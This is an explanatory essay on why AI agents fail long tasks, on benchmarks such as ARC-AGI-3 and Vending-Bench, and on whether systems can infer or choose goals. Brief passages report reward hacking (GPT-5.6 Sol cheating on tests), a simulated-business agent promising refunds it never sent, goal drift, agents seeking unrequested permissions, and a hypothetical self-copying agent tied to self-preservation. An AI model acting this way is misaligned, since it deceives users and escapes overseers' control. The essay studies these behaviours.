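An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be useful if its failures are easy to spot. If four agents each had an independent 46% chance of completing a task, at least one would succeed 91% of the time. Repetition helps less than this calculation suggests, because a model fails some tasks every time. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, though generally not on the same task.

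Naam argues that METR's numbers look badly inflated when compared with real work. From the companies' data, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale, extrapolated from general measures of ability, are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times.

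The rest may come from how varied real work is. With β = 1, a curve that passes through 80% at 16 minutes predicts success on only 26% of three-hour tasks, yet OpenAI reports 46% for tasks of two to four hours. The success rate OpenAI reports therefore falls quite slowly as tasks get longer, and even short tasks often fail. One would expect this if the kind of work matters as much as its length. In that case, an 80% horizon is a poor summary, because a few kinds of work that agents do badly can pull it down to minutes even if agents complete other tasks that take people a whole day.

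The companies' accounts agree with METR's on judgment. OpenAI researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped carry them out. Some researchers on the first stage of training had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. METR also spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, where staff described research as advancing mainly with help from AI rather than through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

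### A port and two research questions

Agents can finish very large jobs when they can check their own progress. For example, agents did most of the work of porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. In a port, the old program shows what the new one should do in every case, and existing tests catch many mistakes soon after an agent makes them. Agents can also do much of the work in parallel, so a port may take people months without being one long task in METR's sense.

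An agent working on a research question has no existing program to check its work against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but the failures were not in the programming, which is what most long-task benchmarks measure.

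### Where long tasks go wrong

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark for studying why agents fail, which failure rates alone don't show. The researchers collected more than 3,100 attempts by agents running on versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, on tasks involving websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

They measured a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so that an agent that spends 50 steps on a short task doesn't count as having done a long one. Finding and buying a pair of headphones under $200, for example, takes eight actions. They then lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as an extra permission check before changing a file, or by combining several independent tasks into one, so the agent also had to keep track of them.

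Performance fell sharply with length, but at very different points. A simulated robot that could reliably move a single coloured cube might fail completely when the task needed three moves in a row, while agents on websites coped with the same number of steps. The kinds of failure changed as well. Wang and colleagues sorted them into seven types:

- missing a change in the environment,
- misreading the instruction,
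- making a false assumption,
- planning badly,
- building on earlier mistakes,
- running out of memory,
- forgetting a constraint.

As tasks got longer, planning and memory errors became the main causes of failure. In one planning error, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before finishing the transfer.

A language model did most of the sorting. On a sample of 40 attempts, its labels agreed well with those of human experts (kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61, so the boundaries between the types are not sharp. The combined tasks also complicate the result, because several independent jobs in a row would not be a long task by METR's definition, and an agent that loses track of them may be struggling with bookkeeping more than with a distant goal.

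Planning can go wrong at the first step. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer questions by following links through a network of facts. They compared three ways to choose the next link. The greedy method took the link that looked best at that moment. Beam search kept several partial routes but still ranked them by how good each step looked. Lookahead followed each option a little further before choosing.

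The greedy method often chose traps, links that looked good at first but led nowhere useful. It usually made its first mistake within a few steps and rarely recovered, and beam search only delayed the problem. All three methods did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and they all failed when forced into a trap. Once a method is in a trap, careful choices later don't help unless it can go back.

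The paper also proves that choosing by such step-by-step scores can be arbitrarily bad. In some environments, these methods get no reward, while looking one step ahead is enough for the best possible result. The proof doesn't cover scores that already include an estimate of future reward, such as the value functions in reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show that reasoning models choose greedily, since they can consider consequences in their written reasoning before they act.

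FLARE, the researchers' remedy, simulates possible futures, uses the results to choose one action, and plans again after taking it. With FLARE, the small Llama model often beat GPT-4o, which reasoned step by step. Both models date from 2024, and FLARE had an exact model of what each action would do. An agent on a real website has to guess, and bad guesses can lead a planner to pursue impossible subgoals, as the robot planners did.

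Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found a slower kind of failure using data from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 office and programming tasks three times. The model failed every time in 65% of the model-task pairs and succeeded every time in 12.5%. Lee studied the remaining 22.5%, where the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty could explain the difference.

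For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful attempts had used, and scored every attempt by its overlap with that list. If the usual tools are search, read, write and email, and an attempt used search, read, write and calendar, the two lists share three of five distinct tools and the attempt scores 0.6. Successful attempts scored 0.06 higher on average than failed ones by the same model. The difference was negligible in the first half of the attempt and became clear only in the last quarter. After one unusual tool call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too.

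Lee interprets this as a cause of failure, reasoning that only chance separates two attempts by the same model. But chance didn't assign the tools directly. An agent might happen to misread a file name early on, try unusual tools because it can't find the file, and fail for the same reason. The misreading would be a confounder, and forcing the agent back to the usual tools wouldn't help. Lee's proposed remedy works under either explanation. When attempts are three quarters done, a monitor could restart the third that have strayed furthest, which Lee estimates would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

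The early traps and the late drift don't contradict each other. Lee left out every task that a model always failed, which would include tasks where the model always chose the wrong plan at the start. A single wrong link in the network of facts could also ruin the whole attempt, whereas an office worker who opens the wrong calendar can close it again.

### Running a business and keeping to the goal

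Few tests last long enough to show what happens over months. In *Vending-Bench*, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, emails suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. No single decision is hard. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more money on average than the one person who tried the task, but every model failed badly in some runs. In one, the agent assumed a delivery had arrived before it had, decided the business was finished, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

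These collapses didn't cluster around the point where the agent's context (the text the model can read at once) was full, so they weren't simply caused by running out of context.

Later models have been much steadier. In the second version of the test, which simulates a year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. It kept the business going but fell far short of the about $63,000 that Andon Labs had estimated a good strategy could earn. It also pursued profit at its customers' expense and promised refunds that it never sent.

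In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents trading simulated stocks would gradually move away from the goal they were given. Each agent received a goal at the start and then faced pressure from its environment towards a different one. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), but every model drifted to some degree. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue earlier patterns of behaviour as the record got longer.

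*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models and found that most resisted the pressure. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many continued in the same direction. This matters for harnesses where several agents take turns, because a strong agent may take over from a weaker one that has drifted. It also suggests that good results from a fresh start don't guarantee good results later in a long task.

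### Learning from the result

Companies improve these agents partly by training them on the outcomes of whole tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more probable. In its simplest form, the change to the network's connection strengths θ after an attempt is proportional to

(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where R is the reward, b is the average reward for that task, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ. The gradient ∇ is the direction of change in θ that would raise this probability fastest.

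Suppose a model tries a task four times and succeeds once. The average reward is 0.25, so every action in the successful attempt gets a push of +0.75, and every action in the three failures gets −0.25. An essential action that occurred in all four attempts gets no net push (0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0), while a useless action that occurred only in the successful attempt gets the full +0.75. The pushes on useless actions average out over many attempts, but more slowly in long tasks, which is the credit-assignment problem.

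Longer tasks also require more agent time for each result. If an attempt takes eight hours and one in 20 succeeds, each success takes 160 hours of agent time, and if none succeeds, the model learns nothing. Some goals also have no quick check. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven progress in programming and mathematics, where a program can confirm the answer, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take a long time to find out whether the choice was good.

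Even when a check exists, it may reward the wrong thing. If exploiting a bug in the tests earns the same reward as fixing the program, training makes the exploit more likely. This could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, though METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

One response is to reward individual steps as well. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find that researchers have turned to step-level signals in both training and evaluation because a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Someone then has to decide what counts as a good step. If trainers reward an agent for running the tests after each edit and evaluators also look for this habit, the agent will seem to have improved even if it finishes no more tasks. Chen and colleagues call this risk of shared bias one of the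 field's main unsolved measurement problems.

### The model and its harness

The other problem they name is separating the model's contribution to long tasks from the harness's. They report that the harness is often what limits an agent, since the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. METR's figures also depend on both, because METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable harness before the main test.

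Part of the confusion comes from vocabulary. Chen and colleagues distinguish a long task, which needs many steps, from a long context, which lets a model read a lot at once, and from long-term memory, which keeps information between sessions. A harness can get a model with a short context through a long task by summarising earlier steps, though the summary may leave out something important. A model with a long context may still have no long-term memory.

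Many failures that look like the model's fault could therefore come from either the model or the harness. Suppose someone tells an agent not to touch the payroll files, and it changes one of them 200 steps later. The model could not have followed the instruction if the harness had dropped it from its summary, but if the instruction was still in the context, the model failed to follow it. Repeating the instruction at every step would help distinguish the two cases, because it would fix the first problem and might not fix the second. HORIZON's label for this kind of failure, forgetting a constraint, covers both.

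Wang and colleagues conclude from HORIZON that larger models alone won't be enough and that planning, memory and control need better methods. Their data show which failures grow with task length, but not whether a better model would make the same mistakes in the same harness. FLARE is stronger evidence that the harness matters, because it changed only how the model chose its actions. OpenAI's success rates rose from March to October, but the company changed both its models and its tools during those months, so the rise doesn't show how much each contributed.

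## Can a system work out or choose a goal that nobody has stated?

The agents that ported Bun to Rust and those that ran a simulated vending machine all began with a written goal. People often begin without one, and may infer a goal from the situation or come up with their own. Inference is much easier to test because the goal already exists in somebody's head or in the rules of a game, so an examiner can check the answer.

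### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that come with no instructions (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

The games contain no words, numbers or familiar objects such as keys and flowers, so a player can't guess the goal from what things usually mean. In an invented example, the player moves a blue square around a maze. A small pattern in the corner rotates whenever the square crosses a white tile, and a similar pattern sits beside a wall at the far end. The player might guess that the wall will open once the two patterns match, and can test this by crossing the white tile again. In the blicket experiments,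 the learner also had to find a hidden rule, but was told what to look for.

The paper divides what the games test into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning. It defines goal-setting as the ability to "identify interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions", and adds that an agent must decide what to aim for from its own drive and from cues in the environment. That definition seems to cover both working out a goal and choosing one, though the games test only one of these.

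Luck plays little part because the designers ran programs that press buttons at random and generally rejected a level if such a program won more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they let some tutorial levels be easier. They also tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level on a first encounter. This is the basis for the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, although a typical person does not solve all of them.

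### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because a player who has understood the goal wastes fewer. For each level, the designers rank the people who finished it by their number of actions and take the middle one as the human baseline, h. If the agent finishes in a actions, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

An agent scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%, if it takes 100 actions and the baseline is 10. Squaring penalizes extra actions more heavily, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% rather than 50%. The limit of 1.15 stops an agent from earning a huge score by finding a trick on one level.

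Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, which makes 15 in total. Here is a made-up game:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | did not finish | 0 |

The agent finished four of the five levels, but its score for the game is (1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 33%. Another rule caps the score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 67%, so the cap doesn't affect this game. The final result is the average score over all games.

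The table follows the paper's text, which caps an agent's score on each level at 115%. The printed formula also squares this cap, which would allow 132% and raise this agent's score to 34%. Under either reading, an agent's score on a game cannot exceed 100%.

The testers stop an agent once it has used five times the human median on a level, and a level finished at that point scores only about 4%. A low score can therefore mean that the agent found the goal slowly. On games with five levels, an agent that matched the baseline on every tutorial level and finished nothing else would score 1/15, or about 7%, so a system that scores below 1% is doing badly even on the tutorials.

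### From under 1% to 100%

All the leading models scored below 1% when the test appeared in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20%. In May, the foundation studied 160 attempts by two newer models that also scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports the foundation's finding that the models sometimes pursued the wrong target.

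Scores then rose within months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and made up a shorthand to track them.

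The foundation released its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. The table shows the percentage scores of four recent models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

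On its results page, ARC Prize confirms the scores in the right-hand column, listing 100.00% for GPT-6.2. The page doesn't name the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter score. The Standard figures for the last three models come only from Faisal's report.

The foundation also ran a public contest on a separate set of hidden games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Contestants could build systems specifically for these games, so their scores don't measure the same thing as the scores of general models.

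### What the harness changes

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and it summarises a long history where a simpler harness would delete the oldest part.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, at most 42 frames would fit. One level in the public games takes people about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

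With both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the later results support its explanation. GPT-6 Astra's score on the Standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, its score stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% across the same effort levels. Extra reasoning apparently made up for some of the missing memory and was hardly needed once the model could remember.

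The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to OpenAI's use of the 99.9% score to announce an era of artificial general intelligence. The foundation itself says it isn't claiming that Astra has reached that level. But the headline separates the model from the harness too sharply, because the Standard harness is also a harness. Its memory limits don't resemble how people play or how companies deploy the models, and a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also score badly.

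In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet instead rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, but concedes that this may make comparisons between companies less equal.

The foundation's early trials show why the first kind misleads. It hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With such a harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The adapter contains no strategy for the games, so its scores are fair evidence of what a model with a working memory can do. The Standard scores are still better for comparing different companies' models.

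### Did the models learn the genre?

Opus 5 and its successors came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so their makers could have trained them on similar games without any leak of the hidden ones. A company could generate thousands of small puzzle games, let a model play them, and reward it for working out the rules quickly.

The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC tests, which used still images. Gemini 3 correctly named the colours in those puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt gave only numbers and did not mention the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers therefore made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

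The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes an independent test of Opus 5 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark, which, like ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with two other models, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor.

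Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, although Witness can't be used to determine what data Anthropic used. The foundation credits Opus 5's gain to better reasoning. Both could be true, since training on puzzle games is one way to improve reasoning about them. A model that has learned how such games usually work will infer the goal of a new one quickly, as an experienced human player does, but may still be slow in a setting unlike any it has practised. The Witness result concerns Opus 5, and the much higher scores since September could reflect either a broader ability or more practice of the same kind.

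### A hidden win condition is still somebody else's goal

ARC Prize writes that its games reward the ability to "set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". Players have to set intermediate goals themselves, such as finding out what the white tile does before they know whether it matters. But the designer fixed the final goal when writing the game.

The instructions to the model contain no rules, but they do include the sentence "Your goal is to win." The model is also shown which level it is on, so it can detect when it has succeeded. In Minsky's terms, the problem is well defined because there is a systematic way to check a solution, and the player only has to discover that check. By September, the foundation had narrowed its description of goal-setting, saying that agents must "identify target future states with only sparse rewards".

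An agent that ignored the wall and used the blue square to visit every white tile would have chosen its own goal, but it would score nothing. People often set their own goals in games, and Lake and colleagues listed examples for Frostbite. No scoring rule based on the designer's win condition can give credit for such goals. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence that a system can infer goals in small, closed worlds, but it doesn't show whether the system can choose its own.

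Inferring a goal is harder outside games because no level counter goes up to show progress. An assistant that tidies a colleague's calendar may not learn for weeks that she had left the gaps on purpose. Watching what people do is only a limited help. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how a machine could infer the reward behind observed behaviour, and noted that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. This is because someone who doesn't care about any outcome has no reason to prefer one action to another.

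Even without that extreme case, one record of behaviour fits many goals. A man who leaves work by the back door every evening may have parked behind the building or be avoiding somebody at the front. Watching him for months won't show which, for much the same reason that the vitamin survey couldn't show whether the vitamin works. An intervention such as moving his parking space might, and so might asking him. A language model has also learned a lot about what people in offices usually want, which should make it good at inferring ordinary goals but more likely to go wrong when a person's goal is unusual.

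### Choosing what to practise

Some systems do choose among goals. Researchers in developmental robotics, who take ideas from how children learn, build agents that set their own practice tasks. The usual difficulty is keeping such an agent from wasting time. An agent that prefers goals it can already reach learns nothing. One that prefers goals it fails at may keep trying an impossible one indefinitely. One that prefers surprises may keep watching static on a television screen, because the pattern always changes even though there is nothing to learn from it.

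Learning progress avoids all three problems by measuring how fast the agent's ability is changing. Let Cₜ(g) be the agent's estimated chance of achieving goal g now, and Cₜ₋ₙ(g) the estimate n training steps ago. Then

LP(g) = |Cₜ(g) − Cₜ₋ₙ(g)|.

The agent usually picks goals with a probability proportional to LP and makes a few choices at random, in case a goal that looked hopeless has come within reach. Suppose a robot has these four goals:

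| Goal | Success before | Success now | Learning progress | Chance of practising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 95% | 95% | 0 | 5% |
| Stack two blocks | 30% | 50% | 0.20 | 58% |
| Carry a cup of water | 70% | 60% | 0.10 | 32% |
| Lift the table | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |

The last column assumes the robot chooses at random 20% of the time. It practises stacking most, because it is improving fastest there. It also returns to the cup, because the formula takes the absolute value, so forgetting counts as a reason to practise. As stacking levels off, the robot will move on to something else.

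The formula needs an up-to-date success rate for every goal. Measuring one rate to within about 10 percentage points takes around 100 attempts, so measuring 10,000 goals takes around a million, and the measurements go out of date as the agent learns. Earlier systems needed fewer attempts because experts sorted the goals into groups and the systems measured each group as a whole, which works only if the experts group the goals well.

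MAGELLAN, which Loris Gaven and colleagues published in 2025, has a language model agent predict its own success rate from the wording of the goal. Goals with related meanings get related predictions, so practice at growing one vegetable also updates the estimate for another that the agent has never tried. The system measures progress by comparing its current predictions with those of an earlier saved version of itself. The researchers tested it in a text-based world where the agent picks up objects and grows plants and animals. Of the methods they compared, only MAGELLAN let the agent fully master a large set of goals that changed over time.

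This is a real choice of goals, and Minsky's idea of an extra reward for curiosity has become a working algorithm. But the choice is narrow, because the designers supplied the set of goals and the check for each one, and decided that the agent should maximise learning progress. The agent chooses what to practise roughly as a student chooses the order in which to revise a syllabus. Learning progress also doesn't measure whether a skill is worth having, so an agent that kept getting better at memorising telephone numbers would keep practising that skill.

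### Inventing a task

A language model can write new goals in words instead of choosing them from a list. In 2025, Asen Nachkov and colleagues let a language-model agent generate its own tasks, store what it learned, and use it in later runs. The agent proposed and completed tasks, but it tended to propose the same kinds repeatedly, and its behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers worded the prompt. The study was qualitative and used a model that newer ones have long surpassed, so it illustrates these difficulties but doesn't measure how large they are now.

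The agent may have originated a goal even though the researchers told it to come up with tasks. If a doctor tells a patient to find a hobby and he takes up the cello, the choice of the cello is still his. The agent's repetition is a better reason for doubt. A person with a hobby builds on it, gets bored, and notices something odd that leads to the next project. An agent that keeps producing variations on one task may only be sampling what its training makes probable after a request for a task. Its dependence on the wording is also a reason for doubt, since a goal that changes whenever somebody rephrases the question has little to do with what the agent has found out about its environment.

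A test could separate these explanations by varying the agent's history while keeping the prompt fixed. If two copies of the agent explored different folders of files and then proposed different projects, each sensible given what that copy had found, their experience would be shaping their goals. If both proposed the same project, the prompt and the training would explain it.

### Choosing a research question

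In practice, self-chosen goals would matter most in research, where useful results are a partial test of whether a question was good. That test takes a long time. Reviewers can rate an idea on paper within minutes, but their ratings may be misleading.

In 2025, Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang measured how misleading it can be to judge research ideas before they are carried out. An earlier study had found that experts judged ideas from a language model to be more novel than ideas from human researchers. Si and colleagues recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources, and each expert spent over 100 hours on the work. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Compared with their scores before being carried out, the language model's ideas dropped significantly more than the human ideas, enough to reverse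 the ranking.

A question can look good without being good, so a system that learns from quick ratings will get better at producing questions that look good. This is a credit-assignment problem in which the outcome takes months to appear. Progress on well-specified research tasks, such as OpenAI's success rates for agents, doesn't show that systems can solve this problem, because a person has already picked the question in those tasks.

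The model in that experiment dates from 2024, and the little newer evidence available points in a similar direction. As of September 2026, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities, even as it announced an automated research intern. METR also found weak judgment in recent models, though one OpenAI researcher credited an agent with important ideas. These reports describe particular jobs in particular companies, and a company may keep people in charge of its priorities for reasons unrelated to what its models can do.

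Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team drew a related distinction in December. The team thinks leading systems showed that year that they can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will target what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas. The designers will still have to decide what counts as a good idea. They could write ARC-AGI-3's win condition in advance, but doing the same for a test of invention would turn it back into a test of inference.

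### Goals that nobody asked for

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents pursued aims that nobody had given them and that their operators didn't want. The agents may have come up with these aims themselves, but at least two other, more ordinary processes can produce the same behaviour.

The first is goal decomposition. An agent told to speed up a website may find that it lacks permission to change the server, and try to get that permission. Nobody asked it to seek more access, but the aim follows from the task. A person in the same position might form the same aim, and then ask her manager. The instruction left out a limit that the user took for granted, so the agent formed a subgoal that the user would have rejected.

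The second is that training may teach a system a different goal from the intended one. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned exactly the same rewards during training, so the agent could have learned either goal, much as a learner with only the vitamin survey might settle on the wrong causal model.

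Current training can leave the same ambiguity. If passing the tests always earns the reward, the goals "fix the program" and "make the tests pass" are indistinguishable until there is a way to do one without the other. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks is what we would expect if it had learned something closer to the second goal, although the wording of the prompts could also explain some of it.

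Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, argued with colleagues in 2025 that current training methods give models goals that nobody specified. Models first learn to imitate human writing, which is full of people who protect themselves and deceive others. Reinforcement learning then favours whatever earns reward, including behaviour the trainers did not foresee. Bengio and colleagues single out self-preservation, which helps with almost any other goal because a switched-off agent can't finish its task. On this account, an agent could show a goal that is not in its instructions and that it never chose.

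These explanations make different predictions, so researchers can test them by changing the assigned task while keeping the agent's surroundings the same. Suppose an agent copies its files to another machine while working on a long job. If it does this only when a shutdown would interrupt the job, the copying is probably a subgoal. If it also does this after the job is finished, the task can't explain it, and the cause is probably something from training or from elsewhere in the agent's input. Changing the wording of the prompt would help separate these two sources. The agent's written reasoning may offer clues, but a model doesn't always write down what determines its actions.

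An aim that survived every such change would be the best candidate for a goal of the agent's own. People's goals also come from somewhere, so an origin in training would not disqualify it, though some would disagree. The retired accountant may have taken up the cello because her grandfather played one, but she could consider other pursuits, say why this one appealed to her, and drop it if it disappointed her. A persistent habit of copying files has none of these features, so it would be a goal that nobody chose, including the agent. Whether anyone should try to build systems that choose in the accountant's way is a separate dispute.

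## Do these problems need new ideas or only more of the present methods?

Researchers give three broad answers. Some think present methods lack a principle, such as an explicit causal model, a world model learned from sensory data, or a goal. Others think a few known pieces are missing and may be developed within years. A third group expects today's language models to close the gaps once companies make them larger, train them on more tasks, and use them for AI research.

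"Present methods" has changed meaning during the debate. In 2018 it mostly meant training a network to predict labels or words. By 2026 it also covered reinforcement learning on the outcomes of whole tasks, and harnesses that let a model run programs and keep notes. Several critics were writing about the older methods, and it isn't always clear whether the newer ones show the critics were wrong or came from following their advice.

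### Pearl's ladder after ChatGPT

Judea Pearl's best argument is the causal hierarchy theorem, which proves that observations alone don't determine the effects of interventions. He proposes giving machines an explicit causal model and rules for calculating with it. In 2018 he went further and claimed that no learning machine of the time could answer a question about an intervention it hadn't encountered before.

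ChatGPT led Pearl to revise his view of the limits set by his ladder of causation. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a 2023 forum post, quotes an interview in which he says he hadn't allowed for training text that itself contains causal information. He said the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had tried the model on his own example of a firing squad, in which a captain gives a signal, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. The question was whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. After some prompting, the model gave an answer that Pearl marked "A+", which was that the second rifleman would still have killed him.

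Pearl gave up a claim about what the data contain, but the theorem still holds. In the same interview he placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program learns from its own moves, which are interventions, but he thinks it can't learn from them what an untried move would do, or what would result from doing A and B together. The first claim seems too strong, since a chess network rates moves in positions it has never seen by generalising from similar ones. The second has more support, since deep-learning models predicted the combined effect of two gene changes poorly.

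StationLM's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026) summarises a January interview in which Judea Pearl told the podcaster Sam Harris that general intelligence requires breakthroughs in causal reasoning, and that more data and computing power won't supply them. One of his complaints is that language models are never trained on hospital data, only on what doctors wrote about the data when they already had a theory of the disease.

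Pearl's claim has changed from "machines can't answer causal questions" to "machines can't work out the answers from raw data". The first version was proved wrong within about five years. The second has held up better, given how badly causal discovery methods did on the records of real companies. But Pearl's own method doesn't get the causal graph from raw data either, because a person has to supply it. A language model trained on what people have written about a subject may be quite good at proposing a graph, which would make it more a part of Pearl's programme than a rival to it.

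### LeCun's bet on the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language is the wrong place to start. He said in Seoul on 12 October that language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video well but do not reliably capture physical cause and effect (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). Machines can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old does without training. He proposes instead a world model that predicts how an action will change the surroundings, so that a system can search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

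LeCun has staked his career on the need for new ideas. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and he raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs. The company uses the joint-embedding predictive architecture, which is also behind Meta's robot planner V-JEPA 2.

Yann LeCun often supports his view that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence with a calculation, which he repeated in an interview covered on 30 November by IT之家's Chinese technology report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or somewhat under 100 terabytes, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second,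 so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes (16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes) through vision.

The arithmetic is right, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a learner can learn from them. By this count, a child who stares at a white wall for an hour takes in seven gigabytes and learns almost nothing, while a physics textbook of a few megabytes contains the results of centuries of experiments. People who are blind from birth also learn what causes what. If the child's only advantage were that she sees more, the causal hierarchy theorem would apply to her as well. But she can also act on the world, for example by pushing a cup off the table, and the calculation omits this.

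LeCun's record of predictions is mixed. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots could say what happens to the object. He could reply that describing the movement isn't the same as predicting it well enough to act, and the state of household robots supports this. But robots also have far less training data than chatbots, so a shortage of data could explain their failures as well as a missing principle could.

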